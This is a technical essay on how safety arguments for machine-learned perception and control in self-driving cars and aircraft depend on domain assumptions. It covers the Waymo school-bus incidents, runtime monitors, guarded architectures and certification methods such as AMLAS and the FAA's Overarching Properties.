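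The incidents had several causes, which affect different parts of the argument. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's first explanation, that the car in the video had approached from an angle where the lights and the stop sign were not visible. If so, D was false, because the design assumed that a stopped bus's signals are visible to a nearby car.

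*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's recall report, which describes a different problem. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A car that had stopped for a bus could determine that it was in the way and drive on. That rule makes sense when a bus is trying to pull out, but not when children are getting off. In that case, a car that followed the rule met S but violated R, so the implication failed.

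Waymo had updated the software by 17 November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes the company's chief safety officer as saying that the cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's total had reached 23 by late January, and that the district said violations had continued after the recall.

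One of these violations, on 12 January, had another cause. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. If the assistant belongs to the environment, D was false because it included the assumption that assistants answer correctly; if the assistant belongs to the system, part of the system violated S. Either way, removing the rule about priority vehicles would not have prevented this violation.

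NHTSA later opened a second inquiry to determine whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* gives the number of vehicles as 2,895 and reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA is also investigating what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, so the causes given here are provisional.

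None of the passing incidents is known to have injured anyone, and Waymo reports 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates. NPR reports that independent analyses support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The cars can have a good average safety record and still have a fault that appears only beside school buses, because driving near them makes up a tiny share of the miles.

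### Changed surroundings and distribution shift

Jackson points out that domain assumptions have to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running in it. An ordinary driver mostly watches the road, but someone who supervises a car that drives itself may soon stop watching. The NTSB described the Tempe operator's long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency". Installing the system had therefore made Uber's assumption of an attentive driver less reliable. Uber had also reduced the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

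People around the machine change their habits too. Blad reports that Atlanta's school district has told its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo car near a stop. This makes children safer, but it also means the absence of injuries is partly due to the bus drivers. An engineer who used that record as evidence about the cars would be assuming that the bus drivers will keep taking extra care.

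For a learned component, the most common false assumption is that the inputs in operation follow the same distribution as the training or test data. Engineers call a violation of this assumption distribution shift. The survey by Li and colleagues uses "no distribution shift" as its main example of an assumption that links the data x to the environment e. The survey's example concerns a monitor based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to put limits on future ones. Those limits are unreliable if the distribution shifts.

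Whether distribution shift makes D or S false depends on how engineers wrote the specification. Suppose S requires the detector to find 99 per cent of pedestrians in images like those in the test set. In fog, the detector can still satisfy S, but D is false because it assumes that the detector will receive such images on the road. If S instead requires the detector to find 99 per cent of pedestrians in all weather, fog makes S false. The choice determines whether the supplier or the car maker has to deal with fog, so the supplier will prefer the first version and the car maker the second.

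This assumption is harder to refute than the one at Warsaw, where a single landing showed that an aircraft can be on the runway without compressing both legs of its landing gear. The test set may contain a few foggy images, so encountering one on the road doesn't refute the assumption. It takes a large sample to show that fog is more common on the road than in the tests, and the car may hit someone before it has collected enough images.

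*From Failure to Alignment* tested a pedestrian detector, trained on a general collection of photographs, in a driving simulator. With fog set to 50 per cent, the detector missed a child in all five runs and sometimes detected an adult late. Retraining on simulated images of children, which had ended the collisions in normal weather, also raised successful braking in fog from 0 to 100 per cent. A smaller repair, using 50 labelled failures, made almost no difference.

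The repair is less impressive than it looks from the figures, because the new training images came from the same simulator as the tests. The network may partly have learned what simulated children look like. Retraining removed the mismatch between training and testing, but the simulator could still differ from a real street.

### Looking for obstacles

Obstacle analysis is a method for finding false assumptions before they cause an accident. It comes from goal-oriented requirements engineering, in which engineers break a goal down into smaller goals and domain assumptions. For example, the goal "pedestrians can cross safely" depends on two smaller goals, that the car detects the crossing and that it then brakes, and on the assumption that the crossing is visible. An obstacle is a condition that prevents the system from meeting a goal, such as fog that hides the crossing.

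In the classical method, engineers take each statement and ask what could make it false. That is difficult for a trained network, because nobody can tell from its parameters that it will miss children. *From Failure to Alignment*, published in June 2026, therefore starts with failures found in simulation:

1. Engineers write a grammar that lists the possible actors, surroundings and behaviours, such as a child who crosses from the left in fog.
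2. A search program generates scenarios from the grammar and favours those that lead to a collision, late braking or needless braking.
3. Engineers discard failures in scenarios that are physically impossible or outside the operational design domain.
4. They group the remaining failures and describe each group as an obstacle.
5. They change S, D or R to deal with the obstacle, then search again.

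In the braking study, the failures fell into three groups: small pedestrians, pedestrians who did not stand out from the background, and poor visibility. Poor visibility violates the assumption that the pedestrian is visible. A child in clear weather does not violate it, so failing to detect the child is a fault in the detector. This distinction affects the fix, because the operational design domain can reasonably exclude thick fog but not children.

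The framework defines an obstacle O by two conditions: D and S entail O, and O implies that R fails. The second condition is too simple, because whether R fails can also depend on S. Braking gently at low confidence prevented most of the collisions, even though the child was just as small. A small pedestrian therefore prevents R only in combination with a particular S, so engineers have to reconsider every obstacle when they change the system.

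The third step is open to misuse. The researchers count 50 per cent fog as a realistic condition and extreme fog as outside the domain, but they give no rule for where the boundary lies. A developer who classed every awkward failure as out of scope would have no failures to report, but the car could operate in very few conditions. Each exclusion therefore needs its own justification and a way to keep the car out of the excluded conditions.

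The search can only combine what engineers have put into the grammar, so the researchers do not claim that it finds every obstacle. A grammar that included people pushing bicycles across the road between crosswalks might have exposed the problem in Tempe. To find the Waymo violation of 12 January, the grammar would have needed a remote assistant who gives wrong answers, and a simulator of streets and weather does not normally include one.

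### An explicit model of the world

A far more ambitious proposal is to put everything that matters about the environment into one mathematical model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

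In D, S ⊢ R, the world model corresponds to D and the safety specification to R. The proposal is meant for AI systems in general, so the model would have to cover whatever such a system might affect, which is a larger domain than that of the lift or the braking car.

The main objection is that nobody could validate such a model. In the formula of Li and colleagues, the verifier establishes only that the model has the property Ĝ. A better verifier does not make the assumption A, that the model matches the world, any more certain. Even the four properties in Jackson's lift example left out two facts that the argument needed. People can check a model's predictions only against situations that have already occurred, but a capable new system may act in ways that nobody has observed and change its surroundings in the process.

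One reply is that the model does not have to be accurate if it is conservative. For example, it can allow any braking deceleration above 4 m/s² instead of stating that the brakes achieve 6 m/s². A perception contract uses the same idea when it permits a range of outputs. This works only for quantities that the model includes. A conservative model of the Warsaw landing would have revealed the delay if it had included wing lift and the load on each landing gear leg. If it had represented touchdown as a simple yes or no, it would have had no numerical value to replace with a range.

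A defender can also limit what the AI system can do. If it can only advise an aircraft to turn left or right, as ACAS Xu does, the model needs to cover little more than the motion of two aircraft. That makes validation much more feasible, but it gives up the generality that made the proposal attractive. The defender can also have the system compare the model with reality during operation and switch to a safe fallback when they disagree, provided that a fallback exists and there is enough time to use it.

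Another reply is that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and they are no easier to validate when left unwritten. If Uber's engineers had written down that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, anyone who knew the road could have objected. This is a good reason to build explicit models, even incomplete ones, but it does not justify calling the result a guarantee about the world, because experts can correct a false statement in a model more easily than they can notice a missing one.

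Proofs with explicit world models were still much smaller in scale in 2025 and 2026, as in the studies of simulated braking and pole balancing. The symbolic world model that Zheng and colleagues want for vehicles and robots was still part of a research agenda.

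## Checking the argument's premises during operation

Nobody can show in advance that a car will meet only dry roads or that its detector will never miss a child. But while the car is driving, a program called a runtime monitor can check for signs that a premise has failed. The car can then switch to a fallback, such as braking to a stop, before it hits anyone.

### What a monitor changes in the argument

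With a monitor, R no longer depends on D and S being true all the time. The argument becomes

(D ∧ S) ∨ A, F ⊢ R

Here ∨ means "or", A means that an alarm comes in time, and F means that the fallback keeps the system safe after every such alarm. If no alarm comes, D and S hold, and R follows as before. If an alarm comes, R follows from F, even if the alarm was false.

Engineers therefore need evidence about how often the monitor misses a dangerous failure, how quickly it reacts, and whether the fallback works in the conditions that set off the alarm. The fallback also has domain assumptions, which must hold even when D has failed. In the braking example, full braking stops the car within 26.25 m on a dry road but takes 35.6 m on a wet one. If the monitor detects a wet road only when the wheels start to slip, the car is already braking 30 m or less from the pedestrian and will hit them.

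The time a monitor takes to react can also use up the safety margin. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) tests a monitor that estimates whether a perception failure is likely to cause a collision. In its best configuration, the monitor took 0.29 seconds on average and spent about three quarters of that time predicting trajectories. A car at 15 m/s travels 4.35 m in 0.29 seconds, which is more than the entire 3.75 m reserve in the braking example. The monitor missed two scenarios that ended in a collision and raised false alarms in 5 of the 76 that did not. A faster method that looked up precomputed values in a table detected about the same share of collisions, but a larger share of its alarms were false.

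False alarms matter for safety because each one triggers the fallback. With a monitor, the limit on failures becomes

P(not R) ≤ P(D or S fails without a timely alarm) + P(an alarm comes but the fallback fails)

Suppose D or S fails on 1 trip in 1,000, and the fallback fails after 1 alarm in 1,000. The table compares two monitors over 100,000 trips.

| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2, more sensitive |
|---|---|---|
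| Trips on which D or S fails | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, trips without a timely alarm | 10 | 1 |
| Trips with an alarm, true or false | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Of these, trips on which the fallback fails | 2 | 20 |
| Limit on failures of R | 12 | 21 |

Either monitor is much better than none, which would leave the limit at 100. The more sensitive monitor catches 99 per cent of the failures instead of 90, but it gives a weaker guarantee because the car uses its fallback ten times as often. It also interrupts one trip in five.

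### Inverting a perception contract

A car cannot directly check a perception contract during operation, because the contract lists the permitted outputs for each true state, and the car does not know the true state and uses its perception network to estimate it. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about verified properties in general, saying that some depend on physical states that nobody can observe or on future behaviour, and others take too long to check.

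In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Yan Miao, Hussein Darir and Sayan Mitra get round this by using the contract backwards. If M(x) is the set of outputs permitted in state x, the inverse contract gives all the states in which an output y is permitted:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

The car then acts as if it were in the riskiest of these states. Suppose a contract permits errors of up to 8 m, and the detector reports a pedestrian at 32 m. The true distance could be anything from 24 to 40 m. The car could not stop in time from less than 26.25 m, but it has been in a safe state at every step so far, so the method rules those distances out. The riskiest remaining distance is 26.25 m, so the car brakes at once.

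According to the accompanying theorem, the corrected system stays safe if the network conforms to the contract and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is plausible for the distance to the vehicle ahead, since braking hard enough for a short gap is also enough for a long one. It is not plausible for lane position, because if the car could be near either edge, steering away from one edge takes it over the other. The researchers' measure of risk combines distance, lane position and heading, with weights they chose by trial to meet this condition.

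They also could not calculate the inverse contract exactly, so they trained a Bayesian neural network to approximate it. The network's weights are random variables, so running it repeatedly on the same perception output gives a set of possible true states. They trained it on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs from three hours of simulated driving.

The test used a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps its lane. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering methods gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With real perception networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios, and left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73 per cent) safe. The paper appeared online in September 2026, but Miao (2024) had already reported the same percentage in a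 master's thesis, *Safe autonomy*.

In the logs of the 12 remaining failures, the true state was at some point outside the set given by the inverse contract, which violates the theorem's first condition. On separate test data, the set contained the true state only 91.2 per cent of the time.

Non-conformance may not be the whole explanation, because the results differ sharply between steering methods:

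| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, modified | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley, modified | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

All three used the same perception networks, the same inverse contract, and the same roads and weather. The contract fails on almost 9 per cent of the test data, so some of the successful runs probably violated it too. The steering method seems to determine whether a violation does harm, but it also affects which states the car reaches and so how often violations occur.

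The corrected car took on average 2.8 per cent longer than a car with perfect perception to complete the 33 scenarios, and never more than 5.2 per cent longer. In clear weather, where it needed no correction, it still took about 2.6 per cent longer. These delays are small, but completion time does not measure how abruptly the car braked or steered.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024) used a similar inverse contract on a quadcopter. Their contract gives a set that contains the true value with high probability, but not with certainty. The quadcopter landed safely with the contract, while a baseline controller without it failed.

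### Monitoring the outputs alone

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate a second version of their weakest assumption that refers only to the network's estimates, not to the true state, so that a program can check it while the aircraft taxis. This version may be stricter, because it has to rule out every sequence of estimates that could be dangerous, whatever the true states were.

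Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, and the network's first estimate makes the controller turn right. The aircraft is then right of the line and heading further right, so only a left turn is safe. The monitor accepts an estimate that leads to a left turn and aborts on any other. The modelled aircraft starts from a known position and moves exactly as commanded, so the monitor can in effect work out its position from the commands, without measuring it. A crosswind would make that position wrong.

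The researchers confirmed that the modelled aircraft never exceeds its limits while the monitor is running. They also calculated that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the trip gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. Given the error rates printed with their model, the monitor has a nearly 8 per cent chance of aborting within the first two estimates. Most of that chance comes from a needless right turn followed by an estimate that fails to reverse it.

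The model ends at the abort, so it does not cover the fallback. The aircraft may then be right of the line and pointing towards the edge of the taxiway, and somebody still has to show that it can stop before it reaches the edge.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector instead monitors the domain assumption that inputs in operation resemble the training data. It scores how unusual each input is, for example by comparing the values the network computes for it with those it computed for the training images, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

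A network may handle an unusual input correctly, such as a pedestrian in a carnival costume, and still make mistakes on ordinary images. In some states, the taxiway network's estimate was exactly right only 31 per cent of the time even though the images were representative, so we would not expect a detector of unfamiliar inputs to flag them.

These detectors are better justified when a proof depends directly on what they measure. The proof by Cheng and colleagues about Audi's network holds only while certain numbers inside the network stay within bounds derived from the training data. A simple program can check those bounds for every image. An alarm means that the proof no longer applies, though the network's answer may still be right.

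A detector of abnormal inputs can have error rates that look low and still be useless in a car. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of normal inputs, then measure how many abnormal ones it accepts. At 30 images a second, a detector that rejects 5 per cent of normal images raises an average of 1.5 false alarms every second. If 1 image in 1,000 is abnormal and the detector catches 95 per cent of those, 98 per cent of its alarms are false.

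The car could wait for ten alarms in a row before it responds. That would remove most false alarms if they were independent, but a single shadow may look unusual in every image and cause ten in a row. Waiting also takes a third of a second, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 5 m.

Engineers have to choose the threshold from test results, and Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold chosen this way provides empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. They add that a shift in the inputs may invalidate those tests. The detector's reliability is therefore least certain in the conditions it is supposed to recognise.

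### Guarding the learned component

A guarded architecture lets a simpler component overrule the learned one. The best-known form, Simplex, pairs a controller that performs well but is hard to verify, and may contain a neural network, with a conservative controller that engineers can verify. Engineers calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the conservative controller can always keep the system safe, and the system switches to that controller at the region's boundary. Jackson and colleagues cite the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

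Besides switching controllers, a system can intervene with a shield, which leaves the learned controller in charge but blocks or changes individual actions that would take the system out of the safe region. Zheng and colleagues suggest using shields for local violations and switching controllers when a wider assumption has failed.

These designs are appealing because R can be proved without referring to the network's behaviour, provided the guard can always tell when to act. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish systems by whether this condition is met. An unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace meets the condition, because a conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. The guard therefore removes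 the need to trust the learned controller for that one requirement.

A self-driving car generally does not meet the condition. Its guard needs the positions of pedestrians and other cars, which it usually gets from the same kind of network it is supposed to guard against. Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

Designers can sometimes change the system so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus that does not need sophisticated perception because it runs on rails or its own track instead of sharing the road. This amounts to narrowing the operational design domain.

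### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues explain why giving the guard its own simple perception does not solve the problem for ordinary cars. They want the guard to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions). A sensitive guard that never lets the car move is easy to verify, and so is a tolerant guard that never intervenes. But a guard that is both sensitive and tolerant seems to need complex perception, which makes it hard to verify.

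In falling snow, lidar pulses bounce off snowflakes near the car, and the software that filters out these reflections is complicated. A simple guard could work without the filter and brake when the share of pulses coming back from nearby reaches a fixed limit. If the limit is 10 per cent, the guard misses a motorcycle that blocks fewer pulses than that. But a limit low enough to catch the motorcycle would also make the car brake for snow on an empty road.

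In certified control, the untrusted software sends the guard a certificate containing its proposed action and the lidar readings it has selected to show that the path is clear. Each reading is physical evidence that nothing blocked the straight line from the sensor to the point that reflected the pulse. The guard only has to check that the readings are genuine, that they reach far enough, and that they cover the path densely enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. The sensor signs its readings with a cryptographic code, which prevents the software from inventing them.

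In light snow, enough pulses pass between the flakes for the software to build a certificate, but in heavy snow there may be too few, and the guard then has to stop the car. Stopping is reasonable because the sensor's range is too short in those conditions, but the car's usefulness still depends on the weather and on how well the untrusted software selects its readings.

The certificate also covers only the present. It can show that the lane ahead is empty, but not that a child on the pavement is about to run into it. A good human driver would slow down for the child. To require the same, a guard would have to recognise children and predict what they will do, which brings back the need for complex perception.

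Some evidence is harder to check than a lidar reading. For example, a certificate showing where the lane is can contain a camera image and the software's proposed lane lines. Jackson and colleagues evaluated their lane-following design in 2020 using simulation and a physical model racing car. In 2021 they proved the lidar checker correct, but they had not yet formally verified a checker for lanes.

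### What remains to be trusted

Ordinary cars already have a guard, automatic emergency braking, which is simple and often uses radar but does not cover enough of the ways a car can crash. Bloomfield and Rushby report tests by the American Automobile Association in which such systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and had no effect on sideways collisions at junctions. They also mention a contrary view, that the variety of accidents matters little in the last second because the car can then only brake or swerve. Engineers then have fewer responses to verify, but deciding when to use each one is harder, because swerving is safe only if the guard can detect what is beside the car.

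A second, independently developed perception system could supply that knowledge, but it may well miss the same pedestrians as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testing whether the two systems fail independently is infeasible. They think using different perception systems probably makes a car safer, but that nobody can say by how much.

They propose using the second system differently, modelled on nuclear power stations. In a power station, an operational system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. The limitation system is there to make shutdowns rare, because they are disruptive and expensive, and it does not need to be reliable enough to guarantee safety. In a car, a second learned system could similarly prevent dangerous situations most of the time, so that a crude but verified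 emergency brake rarely has to act.

This reduces the drawbacks of a crude fallback without making the fallback any more capable. If both learned systems miss a pedestrian, safety depends entirely on the brake. The second system also needs its own sensors or perception software, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that some existing proposals rely on the same model of the world as the main system. But separate models may disagree when nothing is wrong. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević address such false alarms in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, which covers automated driving systems where one channel drives and another checks it.

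Finally, a fallback must put the system in a safe state. Stopping is usually safe for an aircraft on a taxiway, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may be hit from behind. Handing control to a human driver is also risky because the driver may be inattentive, as the operator in Tempe was. A stationary car can endanger others too, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency services in San Francisco. Even a nuclear shutdown can be a complex operation that needs expert staff.

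An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so if a camera-guided landing goes wrong just above the runway, the fallback is to climb away using a controller that does not need the camera. Engineers must show that this works from every height and speed at which the alarm might come. Below some height, climbing away may no longer be possible, and from there to the ground the safety argument again depends on the network.

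## Safety cases and certification in cars and aircraft

Before an airline can fly an aircraft that lands by camera, the manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the safety argument holds, including near the ground, where the argument depends on the neural network. Aircraft developers have traditionally done this by showing that they followed recognised development standards, while car makers more often write a safety case. The two industries' approaches to neural networks are becoming more similar, because the aviation standards assume that engineers can trace every piece of code back to a requirement, and this assumption doesn't hold for neural networks.

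### AMLAS, the York method

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives developers a template for the part of a safety case about a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the original version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its six stages with a car that must obey stop signs.

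| Stage | What developers have to show | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements the component has to meet | Detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 m of it |
| 2. Requirements | What the network must achieve for the component to meet them | Reach a set score in rain, fog, glare and darkness |
| 3. Data | That the data suit those requirements | Remove German signs from the data for a car that will drive in Britain |
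| 4. Learning | That the choice of model and training method was sound | Weigh missed signs against false ones when choosing between trained networks |
| 5. Verification | That the network meets its requirements on data its developers have not used | Add images of half-hidden signs in fog and poor light |
| 6. Deployment | That it still does so in the vehicle | Repeat the tests after compressing the network for the car's computer |

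The process takes four documents from outside as inputs: the system safety requirements, a description of the operating environment, a description of the system and its architecture, and a description of the component's role. The system safety requirements correspond to R, and the descriptions of the environment and the system contain most of D. In the scoping stage, engineers use all four documents to write the component's safety requirements, which correspond to S.

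For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, set for example by comparison with a careful human driver. Engineers then need to know how many signs the car passes, how many images of each sign the decision software needs, and how far the car travels while stopping. This is a sensible way to get from R to S, but the paper gives no figures for any of these steps, so a reader can't check whether 95 per cent is enough.

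An AMLAS safety case is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Claims branch into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence, and boxes beside a claim record its context and assumptions. The top claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. Its four context boxes refer to the descriptions of the environment, system and component, and to the list of requirements. An assumption box states that the system safety process has identified those requirements correctly.

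That assumption includes the claim D, S ⊢ R, so AMLAS is mainly a method for arguing that the component meets S. Hawkins and colleagues say that the safety case for the overall system should contain the full argument and evidence for the assumption. In the braking example, a wet road would make the assumption false, and the component's own safety case would not show this. Salay and colleagues' linking argument is one way to provide the missing argument.

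A context box also receives less scrutiny than a claim, because the pattern does not require evidence for it. Paterson and colleagues suggest that developers may need a separate argument that each context document is good enough, but they leave those arguments out of the diagrams for clarity.

The requirements stage includes an explicit claim that the network's requirements correctly express those of the component. Developers can support this claim by asking experts to review the requirements or by simulating a vehicle whose component obeys them. Simulation comes closer to testing the entailment because it includes the brakes and the road, but it covers only the scenarios that the developers run.

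The stop-sign example shows how easily this link can fail. The component must detect 95 per cent of signs, report false signs in less than 1 per cent of images, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position. Paterson and colleagues combine all three into one requirement on the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A network could reach that score by missing more signs and reporting fewer false ones.

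The proposed justification for the figure is to show that any predicted box with too little overlap also violates the 1.2 m limit. Safety requires the converse, that every box that violates the limit has too little overlap. Otherwise, a network could achieve the score while placing signs in the wrong position.

In the deployment stage, developers keep a log of assumptions about the sensors, the computer, the software libraries and the inputs that the network will receive. Monitors then check the logged assumptions during operation. Paterson and colleagues also want people to keep reviewing whether the requirements are still right. When AMLAS was applied to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer, deployment revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The software could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue. The developers had to return to the hazard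 analysis on which the first stage depends.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They published the code, the safety case and about 185 GB of data, so outsiders can check the argument, which commercial secrecy usually prevents.

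SMIRK uses a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and simple rules reject impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

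| Part of the argument | In SMIRK |
|---|---|
| R | The car brakes automatically if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. |
| D | The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. |
| S | The component identifies pedestrians whenever the radar gives less than four seconds to a collision, and rejects false detections in images unlike the training data. |
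| Measurable limits within 80 m | Accuracy is 93 per cent. There is at most one false detection per 1,000 images. In 99 per cent of sequences of five images, the component misses a pedestrian at most once. The position error is at most 0.5 m. |
| Measurable limit within 50 m | The component misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians. |

The four seconds and the 80 m are consistent, since a car at 70 km/h travels 78 m in four seconds. With the brakes from the earlier example, it needs 41 m to stop, so the network has almost two seconds, or 18 images at ten a second, to recognise a stationary pedestrian. Someone running towards the car at 15 km/h is 94 m away four seconds before they would meet, so the limits begin to apply 0.6 seconds later, when the distance has fallen to 80 m.

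Borg and colleagues checked the four seconds against braking distances, but they took the 93 per cent from an example in AMLAS and then tested whether it worked for SMIRK. As a result, the measurable limits do not entail R. A network that never recognises 1 per cent of pedestrians but always recognises the rest would meet the limits on missed pedestrians, including the one on image sequences.

The same limits are much stricter about scattered errors, although these are much less dangerous. If misses were independent, a network that missed 7 per cent of pedestrians would meet the limit on sequences only 96 per cent of the time, and would have to reduce its miss rate to about 3.3 per cent.

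The safety case relies on the driver to deal with missed pedestrians. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues rated this hazard as highly controllable because the driver can brake. Relying on the driver is more reasonable here than it was in Tempe, since SMIRK's driver steers and controls the speed throughout. They rated needless braking as almost uncontrollable because the driver cannot counteract it. The network that detects unfamiliar images is meant to prevent needless braking.

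However, that second network can only stop SMIRK from braking. It receives an image only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can't help when the detector misses one. If a real pedestrian looks unlike the training data, the network may cancel a correct decision to brake. Making it more sensitive therefore reduces needless braking but increases the risk that SMIRK fails to brake for a real pedestrian.

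The operating conditions contain a similar conflict. They exclude all objects except a pedestrian, but under the data requirements, boxes, cones and other shapes can appear in the same conditions, and SMIRK must handle them. If D holds, these objects never appear, so the car cannot brake for one by mistake and the tests with them are irrelevant. If they can appear, D is false as written.

Those tests matter because a system could meet the limit on false detections and still brake for a cone. A cone in the lane could appear in 40 images during the four seconds. If a single false detection is enough to trigger the brake, a rate of 1 in 1,000 images gives about a 4 per cent chance of an emergency stop, assuming independent errors. The chance could be higher, because the limit is an average over all images and most of the errors may occur in images with cones.

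The simulator supplied eight human figures, and the researchers generated 616 scenarios for each by varying the pedestrian's speed, direction and distance. They used different figures in the training, internal test and verification data because otherwise the network might only have had to recognise figures it had been trained on. The training data contained two men and a woman, while the verification data contained another woman, a child and a male construction worker.

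This makes the test more demanding, but the evidence that the component recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance, as required, then comes from only three pedestrian figures across 1,848 scenarios. If recognition depended only on the figure, three successes would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with failure on more than 60 per cent of all possible figures. The test scenarios also vary distance and angle, so the data provide stronger evidence about those conditions, but they provide little evidence about unusual clothing or body shapes. The requirement covers only upright people, and all the children in the simulator's catalogue are boys.

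Borg and colleagues claim that the evidence is sufficient for the learned component under SMIRK's narrow conditions. They also found that using simulator data especially limits the value of the negative examples. SMIRK's negative examples are five geometric shapes, whereas a real road has animals, bins and shop-window mannequins. They recommend training project teams in how to score detectors, because some familiar measures do not apply. For example, teams cannot calculate the usual false-positive rate, because an image has no definite number of places where the detector correctly found nothing.

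Another lesson is that the whole team has to agree on the formula that developers use to choose between trained networks, because it determines how many missed pedestrians they accept in exchange for fewer needless stops. Choosing this formula is a decision about R, even though it looks like a technical detail of training.

### Overarching Properties in aviation

Aviation researchers have approached the problem through the Overarching Properties, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit. A product has to possess three properties:

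| Property | Meaning | In terms of R, S and D |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour correctly and completely captures the desired behaviour. | S is sufficient for R, given D. |
| Correctness | The implementation behaves as defined in foreseeable operating conditions. | The component meets S wherever D holds. |
| Innocuity | Anything in the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect. | Behaviour that S leaves open does no harm. |

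The match is not exact. Foreseeable operating conditions include known abnormal ones, so an engineer cannot exclude a difficult condition just by leaving it out of D. Innocuity also protects against harms that nobody included in R. If D and S entail R, nothing that S leaves open can violate R, but it can still cause these other harms. For example, a network for detecting runways might meet its specification but use so much computing power that it delays another program.

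In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied the properties to neural networks. They did the study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it does not represent FAA policy. Its hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. "DAL A" is the most demanding level of design assurance, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

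The aircraft has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds a separate network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A filter in front of each network rejects images unlike the training data. The flight management system compares the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

Engineers can show innocuity for conventional software by tracing each part of the code to a requirement and examining whatever is left over. They cannot do this with a network, because its parts do not correspond to separate requirements. Paul and colleagues replace this step with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect, including wrong answers on normal images. The engineers then write a requirement to deal with each one, either on the component or on the equipment that uses its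 output.

This change is useful because a network can give a wrong answer without any part of it malfunctioning, and the rest of the aircraft still has to handle that answer. The resulting argument for innocuity depends on the list of failure conditions, and Paul and colleagues concede that proving such a list complete is hard. The argument also needs only that suitable requirements on the other equipment exist, so someone else has to show that the equipment meets them, using either the existing standards or the same three properties.

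Under the study's example requirement, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check does not detect three networks that make the same mistake. This is a concern because, in the public test data, the example network's error was four to six times as large at night as in other conditions. An announcement also does not steer the aircraft, and one of the study's two scenarios has no human who could take over.

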